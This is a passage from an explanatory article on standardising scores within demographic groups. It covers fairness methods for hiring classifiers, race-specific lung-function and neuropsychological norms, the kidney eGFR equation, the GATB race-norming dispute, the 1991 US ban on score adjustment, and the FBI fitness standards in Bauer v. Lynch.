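| Female native English speakers only | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
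| One model, standardised by speaker | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Standardising by gender changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. For every trait, at least one of the eight separate models did better, and An and Levitan conclude that splitting the data is almost always preferable.

The table gives weaker support than that. The best of eight models looks better partly because it was chosen after the results were known, and it applies to only some of the speakers. Averaged over women and men, the gender-specific models were three points better than standardisation on neuroticism, about the same on two traits, and five to seven points worse on openness and conscientiousness. Each gender-specific model had only about half the training data.

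In the last row, each speaker is a group of one. Standardising each person's speech against their own recordings removes whatever is constant about that person. Accuracy on openness fell from 0.39 to 0.33, and the model did no better than chance on any trait.

The study measured accuracy, not fairness, and separate models are not designed to achieve parity. In the hiring example with a real gap, they would produce the same hiring rates as raw marks, 69% in group A and 27% in group B.

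### A separate cut-off for each group

The most direct way to equalise selection rates is to keep one score and set a different cut-off for each group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this gives the most accurate decisions for any required level of parity.

Suppose the model correctly estimates each person's chance of success, p. Selecting someone instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An employer who must select a fixed share of each group can therefore expect the most correct decisions by selecting the people with the highest p in each group, which means using one cut-off per group. Any other rule with the same selection rates replaces some of these people with others less likely to succeed.

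In the hiring example with a real gap, the most accurate rule with equal selection rates uses cut-offs of 60 in A and 50 in B. It selects half of each group and gets 73% of decisions right. Group-wise standardisation led to the same decisions, so with one bell-shaped feature, no rule with equal selection rates is more accurate.

Separate cut-offs also keep the probabilities calibrated, so the employer can see that the lowest-scoring person hired has a 73% chance of success in A and 27% in B. They also let the employer aim for less than full parity. Cut-offs of 58.2 for A and 50.9 for B give an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 and about 75% correct decisions, compared with 78% when everyone needs a 55. Alternatively, the employer can keep A's cut-off at 55 and lower B's to 46, so that nobody from A who would have passed before is rejected. That selects 69% of each group, but the lowest-scoring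 person hired from B has only a 14% chance of success.

Separate cut-offs for each group can also equalise selection rates when features are skewed or correlations differ between groups. In the two-feature example, cut-offs of 1.80 and 2.21 on the summed z-scores select 12.2% of each group.

Lipton and colleagues compare this with group-blind training, which uses the group label to build the model but not to make decisions. In a simulation, employers had hired on experience alone, and men had more of it. Group-blind training nearly equalised hiring rates by rewarding long hair, which was more common among women. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost their places because their hair was short, and some less experienced men with long hair gained places.

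They found the same effect in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to simulate bias. Group-blind training newly rejected 43 applicants, including five women whose other features resembled men's. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 0.71 to at most 0.78. Separate cut-offs raised the ratio to about 1.00, and their accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of group-blind training.

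On five public datasets, they set separate cut-offs to match the accuracy of the group-blind model and compared the ratios of selection rates:

| Prediction | Ordinary model | Group-blind training | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Response to bank marketing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit default | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
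| Customer leaves | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Separate cut-offs were clearly closer to parity in four of the five. The experiments used only one group-blind method, which the paper describes as relying on approximations, but the proof covers all such methods. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are the true ones. If past decisions were biased against some members of B more than others, separate cut-offs would still select the wrong people from B.

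### Choosing between them

| Method | What it makes equal | Needs a new person's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Group-wise standardisation | Mean and SD of each feature | Yes |
| Disparate impact remover | Whole distribution of each feature | Yes |
| Optimal transport | Joint distribution of the features | Yes |
| Lazri and colleagues' mapping | Distribution of one model's scores | Yes |
| GroupMixNorm | Mean and SD inside the network during training | No |
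| Label normalisation | Mean and SD of the training labels | No |
| Unbiased binning | Group mix in each bin | No |
| Reweighing | Base rates in the training data | No |
| Separate models | Nothing | Yes |
| Separate cut-offs | Selection rates at the chosen cut-offs | Yes |

The simple z-score is enough when measurement bias has shifted or stretched a group's values, the features are continuous with similar shapes in each group, and a linear model combines them. If correlations within the groups are also similar, more elaborate matching removes almost nothing more. An analyst can check this by comparing the groups' score distributions on people outside the training data.

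Ranks are worth using for skewed features such as income if each group has at least a few hundred people. Matching features jointly makes sense if the z-scores leave a large gap because correlations differ between groups, or if the model is nonlinear. Joint matching needs large groups, and an organisation that must explain its decisions should first ask whether a separate cut-off for each group would be enough.

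An employer that only wants equal selection rates has little reason to change the features, because separate cut-offs achieve that directly and leave the probabilities unchanged. If the probabilities are wrong because the test understates one group's ability, the employer needs to correct the features or recalibrate by group instead. Separate models suit cases where the same feature means different things in different groups and each group has enough recorded outcomes to train on.

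When a new applicant's group is unknown, the remaining options are to use a method that needs the group only in training, or to remove the features that reveal it. Label normalisation is the natural choice if the raters were biased and the features were not. With the other methods, the analyst should check who gains and loses within each group, since a model that doesn't have the group as an input may give higher scores to applicants with an irrelevant trait associated with one group, as long hair is with women.

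## What has medicine learned from race-specific reference values?

Lung medicine has probably used group-wise standardisation for longer, and on more people, than any other field. For decades, clinics compared each patient's breathing test results with those of healthy people of the same race. Removing race from the comparison changes whether millions of Americans' results are classed as normal or abnormal, but the results predict illness and death about as well as before.

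### How a breathing test becomes a z-score

In spirometry, the most common lung test, a patient blows as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records how much air comes out in total (forced vital capacity, or FVC) and how much comes out in the first second (FEV1). Both depend on age and body size, so 2.6 litres could be healthy for a small 70-year-old and a sign of disease in a tall 30-year-old. Software therefore predicts what a similar healthy person would blow and converts the reading:

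z = (reading − predicted reading) / SD among similar healthy people

Clinics usually call a z-score below −1.645 abnormal, because only 5% of healthy people in the comparison group score lower. Until recently, that group consisted of people of the same age, height, sex and race as the patient.

Separate racial norms for lung function date to the 1850s, according to Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*. For much of their history, they simply reduced the predicted reading by a fixed percentage. Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, describe older equations that lowered it by 12% for Black patients and 6% for Asian patients. In 2012, an international research group, the Global Lung Function Initiative, published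 separate equations for four groups. *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012* (2025) reports that these equations were based on 74,187 healthy non-smokers, of whom 77.4% were White and 4.8% African American.

Ekström and Mannino applied the 2012 equations to 3,130 Black American adults. Their predicted FEV1 averaged 3.5 litres by the norms for White people and 3.0 litres by the norms for Black people. Suppose the SD among healthy people is 14% of the predicted reading. A Black patient who blows 2.6 litres then gets these results:

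| | White norms | Black norms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reading | 3.5 litres | 3.0 litres |
| SD | 0.49 litres | 0.42 litres |
| z-score | −1.84 | −0.95 |
| Percentage of predicted reading | 74% | 87% |
| Result | Abnormal | Normal |

Any reading between about 2.3 and 2.7 litres is abnormal by one set of norms and normal by the other.

As in dementia screening, the means and standard deviations come only from healthy people, so the method equalises average z-scores among healthy people, not patients. A group with more lung disease would still have a lower average z-score.

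In 2022, GLI researchers published a single set of equations, GLI Global, that use only age, height and sex. The researchers used data from the same 74,187 people but gave more weight to smaller groups. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* (2025) describes the result as a weighted average of the race-specific equations. "Race-neutral" therefore means that a clinic doesn't need to know the patient's race, although the norm still depends on which groups supplied the data and how much weight each received. The American Thoracic Society, the main professional body for lung doctors in the United States, recommended the new equations in 2023.

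### Who moved between normal and abnormal

Moffett and colleagues applied both sets of equations to 8,431 Black and White patients at one American hospital. Removing race from the equations lowered the average FEV1 z-score by 0.43 for Black patients and raised it by 0.38 for White patients. The table shows the share of each group with three kinds of impairment, which are restrictive (the lungs hold too little air), obstructive (the air comes out too slowly) and nonspecific (a low reading that fits neither description).

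| Impairment | Black, race-specific | Black, race-neutral | White, race-specific | White, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 26.8% | 37.5% | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| Nonspecific | 3.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Obstructive | 19.9% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 25.1% |

Diagnoses of obstruction barely changed because doctors base them on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. Black patients' predicted values are lower for both measurements, so most of the difference cancels out. Group norms may be unnecessary when a feature can be turned into a ratio of this kind.

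The rise in restriction among Black patients calls for some caution. A restrictive diagnosis also requires a low total lung capacity, and the norms for that came only from White people, whichever spirometry equations the researchers used. Some of the 37.5% may therefore reflect a White norm rather than a race-neutral one.

Projections from survey data suggest that a national switch away from race-specific reference values would change the impairment status of about 12.5 million Americans. The number of Black people with a restrictive or nonspecific pattern on spirometry would rise by about 2.3 million, or 141%, while the number of White people with such a pattern would fall by about 5.4 million, or 69%.

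### Pay and jobs

American agencies use the same readings, often as a percentage of the predicted value, to decide who receives money and who may do certain jobs. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives a 10% disability rating for an FEV1 between 71% and 80% of the predicted value. The patient who blew 2.6 litres would qualify under White norms (74%) but not under Black norms (87%).

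Under the national projections, the race-neutral equations would raise annual disability pay by about $1.1 billion (17%) for Black veterans and lower it by about $0.5 billion (1%) for White veterans. The VA has disputed that payments would change so much.

For jobs, the effect is the opposite. Under the standard for firefighters, about 754,000 Black adults would newly fail the lung test and 1.27 million White adults would newly pass. Most of these people will never apply to be firefighters, but the figures show that a lower reading can keep someone out of a job, even though it can also help them get compensation.

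Companies have used race norms to try to limit what they pay injured workers. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1990s lawsuit in Baltimore against Owens Corning, which made asbestos products. The company argued that Black workers could not join a class action over lung damage because they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. Under those criteria, a Black worker needed a lower lung-function reading than a White worker of the same age and height to count as injured. The judge rejected the argument in 1999.

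Khazanchi and colleagues also question whether race belongs in decisions about work at all. A 1974 study of 244 men exposed to asbestos found no racial difference in the breathing capacity men needed to reach a given level of exercise. That is a reason to judge fitness for a job by capacity in litres, without adjusting for race. The American Social Security Administration does this for total disability, using tables that ignore race. But the study also found lower average readings among healthy Black men, and doctors used that finding to justify race-specific norms.

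### Which norms predict illness better?

Most studies have found that race-specific z-scores predict illness no better than race-neutral ones. If healthy Black people simply have smaller lungs, the race-specific scores should predict better, because a Black patient with a reading of 2.6 litres should be in better health than a White patient of the same age, sex and height with the same reading.

Ekström and Mannino followed 14,123 American adults from a national survey. Of the Black participants, 36.9% had impaired FEV1 by White norms, but only 9.3% did by Black norms. About 28% of Black participants were therefore normal by Black norms but not by White norms. Compared with Black participants who were normal by both, this group had a 48% higher rate of breathlessness and an 87% higher death rate.

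The middle group's worse health doesn't by itself show that Black norms are wrong, because that group had lower readings by definition, and lower readings usually go with worse health whichever norm a clinic uses. Comparing Black and White people with similar readings is more informative. Among people who were normal by White norms, Black and White people had similarly low rates of breathlessness and death. Ekström and Mannino also cite an analysis of an earlier survey in which a low reading had similar implications for mortality in both groups.

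This comparison can still mislead, because death rates at the same reading could be equal even if the reading means something different for each group. Suppose healthy Black people do have smaller lungs, but Black patients also receive worse medical care. The worse care could raise their death rate to match that of White patients with the same reading.

Other studies compare how well each kind of z-score ranks people by risk. Ekström and Mannino found no difference between race-specific and White norms. Models using either classified 71% of people correctly for breathlessness and scored 0.77 for mortality on a measure similar to AUROC. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (2023) found no advantage for race-specific equations in explaining breathlessness or damage visible on chest scans.

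The largest comparison used data on about 369,000 people. Switching to race-neutral equations changed the AUROC-type score by between −0.008 and +0.011 across outcomes that included hospital admission, new asthma and death. This is weaker evidence of equivalence than it looks, because the score depends on how pairs of people rank against each other, and changing racial norms hardly affects the order of two White people. One of the main datasets was 95% White, so about 90% of its pairs consisted of two White people.

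The differences are clearer at the cut-off that clinics use. For most outcomes, race-neutral equations flagged more Black participants, both among those who had the outcome and among those who did not. They flagged fewer White and Hispanic participants in both categories. Removing race therefore acted much like moving the cut-off for each group, as centring did in the blood-test example.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what later happened to reclassified patients, using data from 24,662 people who had repeated tests at a Boston hospital. With the race-neutral coefficients, 19.2% of the 988 Black patients moved from normal to abnormal on at least one measurement, and 15.0% of White patients moved from abnormal to normal. The table shows how fast Black patients' readings fell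 each year.

| Black patients' status | Yearly fall in FEV1 | Yearly fall in FVC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal by both equations | 1.59% | 1.16% |
| Normal by race-specific, abnormal by race-neutral | 2.06% | 1.08% |
| Abnormal by both equations | 1.89% | not reported in the main results |

The FEV1 figures fit the idea that race norms had hidden real disease, because the reclassified patients declined about as fast as those who were abnormal by both equations. But only 110 Black patients were reclassified on FEV1, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the FVC results don't show the same pattern. The study is therefore weaker evidence than Vyas and Levy (2026) suggest in *From Recommendation to Reality*, where they call it reassuring evidence that the new equations find true disease.

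A more sceptical paper, *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025), reports a 15% false positive rate when race-neutral equations identify a restrictive pattern. It counts a result as false whenever the race-specific equations disagree, so the 15% would be an error rate only if the race-specific equations were right.

Vyas and Levy point out that lung medicine has no definitive test to settle the matter. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that race improves prediction, but it does not show that every newly abnormal result reflects disease.

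### What explains the gap?

Critics of race norms argue that the "healthy" Black people in the reference data may already have suffered harm. Researchers excluded smokers and people with symptoms but could not exclude everyone who had grown up with dirty air or a poor diet. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (2023) considers such causes more plausible than innate racial differences. If the critics are right, a lower norm treats this harm as normal, and a Black patient with lungs damaged by pollution looks healthy when compared with others who were also harmed.

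Defenders of race norms reply that some of the gap is genetic. Ekström and Mannino cite studies in which people with more African ancestry had lower readings, even after researchers adjusted for income, access to healthcare and important environmental exposures. These adjustments are never complete, because surveys can't record everything a person breathed or ate as a child. Even if ancestry matters, race is a crude measure of it. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026), a study at a hospital serving many poor patients, the "Black" group included both African and Caribbean immigrants and Black Americans whose families had been in the country for generations, and technicians had sometimes guessed a patient's race.

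Even if the cause were known, the choice of norm would still depend on the decision being made. A doctor needs to know whether a reading predicts health problems, whatever made the lungs small. A court that compensates asbestos workers needs to know how much lung function each worker has lost. A worker who now blows 2.6 litres has lost 0.4 litres if their healthy reading was 3.0, but 0.9 litres if it was 3.5.

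The strongest case for group norms is in estimating how much lung function a worker has lost, since a more accurate estimate of the starting point gives a fairer estimate of the loss. But a racial group's average is still a poor guide to one worker's original lung function, and a test taken when the worker was hired would be far better.

### What people can lose when race is removed

Ekström and Mannino favour a common norm, but they warn that using White norms for everyone could label almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function. Some would have unnecessary tests and treatment, and others could lose access to jobs or surgery.

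Lung cancer surgery is the most serious example. Removing part of a lung is dangerous for someone with little lung capacity to spare, so surgeons check the patient's readings first. Vyas and Levy describe a study by Bonner and colleagues (2023) suggesting that surgeons may be less willing to offer an operation to Black patients when race-neutral equations lower their results. Some patients could miss an operation that would have cured them, while others could avoid one that was riskier than their old results suggested. Because the new equations change the results but not the patient's lungs, surgeons who set their limits for operating using the old norms need to check whether those limits still make sense.

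White patients can lose access too, because their results look healthier under the new equations. Trials of cystic fibrosis drugs often accept only people whose FEV1 is between 40% and 90% of the predicted value. *Spirometry thresholds for clinical trial eligibility* (2025) calculated that switching to the new equations would push more than 700 of the 8,182 people in a British patient registry above the upper limit. It recommends widening the range to 30–95%.

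Khazanchi and colleagues acknowledge that some workers will lose disability pay, and suggest a period in which agencies accept both kinds of result. They also want agencies to consider symptoms and what a person can do, and to rely less on sharp cut-offs, which can turn a small change in a norm into a large change in income. Their criticism applies to all lung norms, because the evidence that lung readings measure someone's ability to work is weak.

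### The NFL concussion settlement

Psychologists use demographic norms for tests of memory and thinking, and many of these norms took race into account. One aim, as with the education-based norms described earlier, was to prevent false diagnoses of dementia. The same norms were also used to decide who got paid in a settlement with retired American football players.

The National Football League (NFL) agreed to compensate former players with dementia and other conditions linked to head injuries, in a deal worth about $1 billion. Psychologists assessed players' claims by comparing their test scores with those of similar healthy people. They often used norms, first published in 1991 and revised in 2004, that had separate averages for Black and White adults, with lower averages for Black adults.

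Suppose a claim requires a score at least 1.5 SDs below normal. The White norm is 50, the Black norm is 44, and the SD is 10 for both (these figures are invented). A player who scores 34 is 1.6 SDs below the White norm and qualifies. Under the Black norm, he is 1.0 SD below and does not qualify. The highest qualifying score is 35 for a White player and 29 for a Black player.

Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued over the practice in 2020. In June 2021, the NFL promised to stop using race norms. In March 2022, a judge approved a change to the settlement that removed the norms and provided for rescoring of affected claims. By August 2022, more than 300 Black players whose claims had originally failed had qualified for payments or league-funded medical treatment.

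Those 300 cases show that the choice of norm decided many claims, but not which norm was better at detecting dementia, because the new scoring changed the standard without adding any information about the players' brains. As with the asbestos workers, the question was how far each man had declined, and a score from early in his career would have been a better baseline than any group average.

In November 2021, a committee of the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology supported ending the use of race in test norms. Removing race can bring back the risk of false diagnoses among people with little schooling. Norms based on education would address that risk more directly, although years of schooling are a poor measure of its quality.

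### The kidney equation did something different

The best-known dispute over race in medicine concerns the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until 2021, the standard equations multiplied the result by a fixed factor if the patient was Black. The factor raised the estimate by about 16% to 21% (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

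The kidney equation adjusted the estimate of kidney function itself for race, whereas race-specific lung norms leave the measured volume unchanged and change what counts as normal. The equation did not standardise within groups, because it did not compare patients with a mean and SD for their race, but the effect on patients was similar. In the United States, people can begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have received a result of about 21 or 22 and had to wait until their kidneys got worse to begin accumulating time.

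Kidney specialists published an equation in 2021 that estimates kidney function without using race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the organisation running the American transplant system banned race-based estimates in July 2022. In January 2023, it told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. Lung medicine has no comparable national programme, though Khazanchi and colleagues suggest encouraging people to have old disability ratings reviewed.

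Kidney medicine dropped race from its equations faster than lung medicine did. One reason may be that doctors can check a kidney equation by injecting a substance and measuring how fast the kidneys remove it. The VA adopted the new kidney equation in 2021 but has held off on making the change for lungs. In *Reply to* (2024), a response to a letter from critics, VA officials List, Au and colleagues defend the distinction by pointing to differences in the data and methods behind the two recommendations.

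### Why norms for men and women cause less argument

The race-neutral lung equations still use sex. On average, men have larger lungs than women of the same height, mainly because their chests are bigger. If doctors used a single norm for both sexes, they would label too many healthy women as ill and miss disease in men.

The main objection to race norms is much weaker when applied to sex norms. Brothers and sisters usually grow up in the same homes, with the same air and family income, so poverty and pollution are unlikely to explain most of the gap between men and women. Black and White Americans often grow up in different neighbourhoods with different levels of pollution, which makes it much harder to separate biological differences from the effects of harmful conditions. Sex is also easier to record consistently than race, whose categories vary between countries and over time.

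Sex-specific lung norms could still hide harm. Where women cook over smoky fires and men do not, a norm based on local women would make some smoke damage look normal. Clinics are also unsure which norm to use for some transgender and intersex patients. And sex norms are unsuitable for judging whether someone can do a job that requires the same amount of air from everyone.

Khazanchi and colleagues point out that cut-offs based on a percentage of the predicted reading flag too many women and older adults as abnormal, because they don't account for differences in spread. Suppose the SD is 14% of the predicted reading in younger adults and 20% in older ones. A cut-off at 80% of the predicted reading would flag 8% of healthy younger adults and 16% of healthy older ones. A z-score cut-off of −1.645 would flag 5% of each group, so dividing by the SD corrects an error that adjusting the average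 alone would leave.

### Where medicine stood in late 2026

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review by the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are giving up tools that take race into account. Vyas and Levy count at least eight clinical algorithms from which experts have removed race since 2020. But The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, five laboratory tests and guidance on 15 medications that still use race or ethnicity.

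Not every clinic has adopted the new recommendations. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the kidney equation unevenly, even though it is five years old. Lung clinics are probably further behind. For *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 lung specialists in early 2024. Of those who answered the question, 54% said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation. Only 9% of all respondents wanted to keep using race-specific equations exclusively, but a quarter named misclassified disease as the main disadvantage of dropping them. Nearly all worked at universities, and only 29% of those invited replied, so the figures may not represent ordinary clinics.

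The VA suspended its switch to race-neutral lung-function equations, citing the need for more evidence on disability pay and cancer surgery. Some of its clinicians objected in *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* (2024), reporting that six of the eight facilities in their regional network had already switched. Rules on compensation and workplace safety have also been slow to change. Khazanchi and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, three federal agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes. The American Medical Association had agreed to remove them from its widely used guide to rating impairment but had not yet published the new version.

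Clinics that switch equations also have to explain the change to patients. A Black patient whose z-score was −1.4 last year could get −1.8 this year and be classed as abnormal without losing any lung function. Brems and colleagues asked specialists two questions about how race affects the results, and only half of those who answered both got both right. To tell whether a patient's lungs have changed or only the reference values, a clinic has to compare the measured volumes in litres or recalculate the old results with the new equation.

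## Is it lawful to adjust by group?

Adjusting by group is mostly unlawful in American hiring. Since 1991, federal law has banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, and the ban probably also covers a classifier that standardises its inputs within groups. One appeals court, however, has allowed separate fitness standards for men and women. European law also restricts the practice, and outside employment its legality depends on the statute.

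### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The United States Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), 12 short tests of abilities such as arithmetic, vocabulary and finger dexterity. State job centres used it to decide which applicants to send to employers. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below White applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson writes in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that officials feared this gap would deter employers from using the test, because an employer who selected far fewer minority workers could be sued.

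From 1981, the service gave state offices tables for converting raw scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and "other", which mostly meant White and Asian. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became:

| Applicant's group | Reported percentile |
|---|---|
| Black | 79 |
| Hispanic | 62 |
| Other | 38 |

The offices then referred applicants in order of these percentiles. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, this gives the same order as group-wise z-scores.

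Applicants didn't know about the conversion. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes an applicant named Holman who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to a handout he received, a score of 50 would put him above 49% of test-takers nationwide, but the percentile compared him with only one racial group.

In 1986, the Justice Department threatened to sue, calling the scheme reverse discrimination. The employment service agreed to stop expanding it until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the test and the scoring.

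### The 1989 review

The committee explains its reasoning in *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report. It found that the test did not generally underestimate Black workers. If anything, Black workers got slightly lower ratings from supervisors than White workers with the same raw score. But the test predicted performance weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.3. With that correlation, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance.

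A weak test misclassifies many people, and its mistakes affect groups unequally when one group has lower scores. The committee illustrated this with 91 White and 45 Black employed carpenters, using arbitrary pass marks for the test and for the supervisors' ratings. The last column below shows Gottfredson's simulation of an adjustment that gives good Black carpenters about the same chance of passing as good White ones.

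| | White | Black | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who fail the test | 15% | 50% | 13% |
| Poor workers who pass the test | 45% | 17% | 59% |
| People who fail the test but are good workers | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| People who pass the test but are poor workers | 13% | 38% | 55% |

Before any adjustment, good Black carpenters were more than three times as likely as good White ones to fail the test. Yet Black carpenters who passed were also about three times as likely as White ones to be poor workers. The committee recognised that a test can avoid both problems only if it predicts perfectly or if scores and performance have the same distribution in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result in 2016. The figures are rough because there were only 45 Black carpenters, and they depend on the supervisors having rated everyone fairly.

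The committee decided that able workers should have about the same chance of referral whatever their group, because a test's failings should not fall hardest on people already burdened by discrimination. It worked out how large an adjustment this requires. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores and r the correlation between test and performance, with everything measured in standard deviations. If the same line predicts performance in both groups, their average performance differs by rm. Among people who perform equally well, the gap in test scores is then

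m − r × rm = (1 − r²)m

With r = 0.3, the adjustment is 0.91m, so within-group percentiles, which remove the whole gap, are nearly right. With r = 0.8, the adjustment would be only 0.36m. The committee's argument therefore supports full group-wise standardisation only when prediction is poor.

The committee also estimated that an office referring 20% of majority applicants would refer 4% of minority applicants if it used raw scores and 20% if it used within-group percentiles. Switching to percentiles would lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if the test overpredicts Black workers' performance. The committee considered such a drop trivial for an employer who takes one applicant in three, but much more serious for one with 10 or 20 candidates per job.

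It recommended keeping the adjustments but changing how offices used them. An office would refer everyone who qualified on either raw or within-group scores, and leave the choice to the employer. Each applicant would receive a percentile labelled with the comparison group, and their chance of being an above-average worker. That chance would be 40% for a Black applicant at the 50th percentile of their group and 50% for a White applicant at the same percentile of theirs.

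Both the test and its scoring had critics. In 1988, before the committee's final report, the civil rights lawyer Richard Seymour recommended that job centres stop using the test for referrals, and argued that relying on such tests amounted to "an affirmative-action program for whites". After the report appeared, Gottfredson argued that every unbiased but imperfect test fails the committee's standard when group averages differ, so only a test biased in favour of the lower-scoring group could pass. She also pointed out that wrongful rejections affect low scorers of every race, whereas the adjustment went to all Black and Hispanic applicants and helped the highest scorers among them first.

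Gottfredson is right about the arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't show which errors matter most. Her stronger complaint is that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific finding. The committee did claim "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores in its report, although the data on the carpenters fit the opposite policy equally well.

### The 1991 ban

By Gottfredson's account, the review briefly strengthened the case for race-norming. Staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, used the review's reasoning to threaten large companies with lawsuits unless they race-normed their tests. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative record of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When the public learned of this, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were already struggling to deny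 that it would impose quotas. They accepted a ban on adjusting scores, which had support from both parties and almost no opposition.

The ban is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011). It applies when an organisation selects or refers people for employment or promotion. The organisation may not do any of the following on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin:

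- "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests
- "use different cutoff scores for" them
- "otherwise alter the results of" them

In the running example, converting a mark of 58 to −0.2 for a member of A and +1.0 for a member of B adjusts the score, and requiring 65 from A and 54 from B uses different cut-offs. The text has no exception for biased tests, so it appears to forbid an employer from adding ten marks for members of B, even with proof that the test understates their ability by ten. The safer remedy is to repair or replace the test. The ban does not mention age or disability, and it does not cover loans, medical tests or college admissions.

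### Does the ban cover a classifier's inputs?

Congress wrote the ban with percentile tables in mind. A modern hiring classifier might instead standardise thousands of measurements within each group, then apply the same formula and cut-off to everyone.

In *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 328 articles on measuring and reducing bias in algorithms and asked which methods an employer could lawfully use. They conclude that any method that transforms a person's features according to their group is unlawful in hiring, because it is disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait), "subgroup norming" of the kind Congress banned, or both. They consider a system probably illegal if, once deployed, it needs a new applicant's race or sex to produce a score.

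The case for a narrower reading starts with the words "scores", "results" and "tests". A count of the words someone uses in an interview is not obviously a test score, and the classifier's final score would not be adjusted. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) examined these terms one by one when deciding whether the state could continue "expanded certification", which adds candidates from under-represented groups to the list considered for a job. The Attorney General found that the ban on different cut-offs did not unambiguously prohibit this, partly because Senator Edward Kennedy had described a cut-off as the minimum score needed to be considered at all. But expanded certification, unlike group-wise standardisation, does not change anyone's scores.

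Hickman and colleagues also acknowledge that some legal scholars, including Deborah Hellman, think employers could lawfully use separate models for separate groups. A supporter of that view could argue that the group label in such models only helps to interpret the evidence about a person and doesn't count for or against anyone.

The broader reading is more convincing. Group-wise standardisation in effect gives each group its own formula, so two people with the same record get different scores because of their group. If the only feature is a test mark, adjusting the input is the same operation as adjusting the score. Even if a court decided that the 1991 ban did not cover inputs, an applicant could still sue under the general rule against disparate treatment.

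If Hickman and colleagues are right, an American employer can't avoid the problem by having a compliance team convert the features, because the applicant's group would still affect the score. Methods that use group labels only in training are legally safer. An employer could choose the model with the least unequal outcomes from several equally accurate ones, balance the training data, or penalise unequal outcomes during training. Hickman and colleagues consider these methods lawful but note that no court has confirmed this.

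### Can a group-blind model be disparate treatment too?

An employer can deliberately treat women and men differently by using a model that never receives an applicant's sex. For example, the model in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues rewarded long hair, and an employer who used it would have chosen that formula to favour women.

Some of the law supports treating adjustment by group as discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did much better than Black ones. Everyone had taken the same exam, but the Supreme Court held that discarding the results for that reason was disparate treatment. To do so lawfully, an employer would need strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a lawsuit over unequal outcomes. Hickman and colleagues therefore advise making any changes before using the model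 on real applicants.

A supporter of group-wise standardisation could argue that if both methods deliberately favour a group, the law should prefer the one that does so openly and doesn't penalise women with short hair. A court could also use the same comparison to forbid both. In practice, the group-blind model is much easier to defend, because a rejected applicant can't point to a different rule for people of another sex and would have to prove why the employer chose the formula.

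### *Bauer v. Lynch*

Jay Bauer trained to be an FBI agent in 2009 and failed the fitness test because he did 29 push-ups. Men needed 30 and women needed 14.

The Fourth Circuit's *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) describes how the FBI set these standards. It tested 258 men and 64 women, calculated each sex's mean and standard deviation in four events, and put the minimum one standard deviation below the mean. Every trainee therefore needed a group-wise z-score of at least −1 in each event:

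| Event | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Push-ups | 30 | 14 |
| Sit-ups in one minute | 38 | 35 |
| 1.5-mile run | 12 min 42 s | 13 min 59 s |
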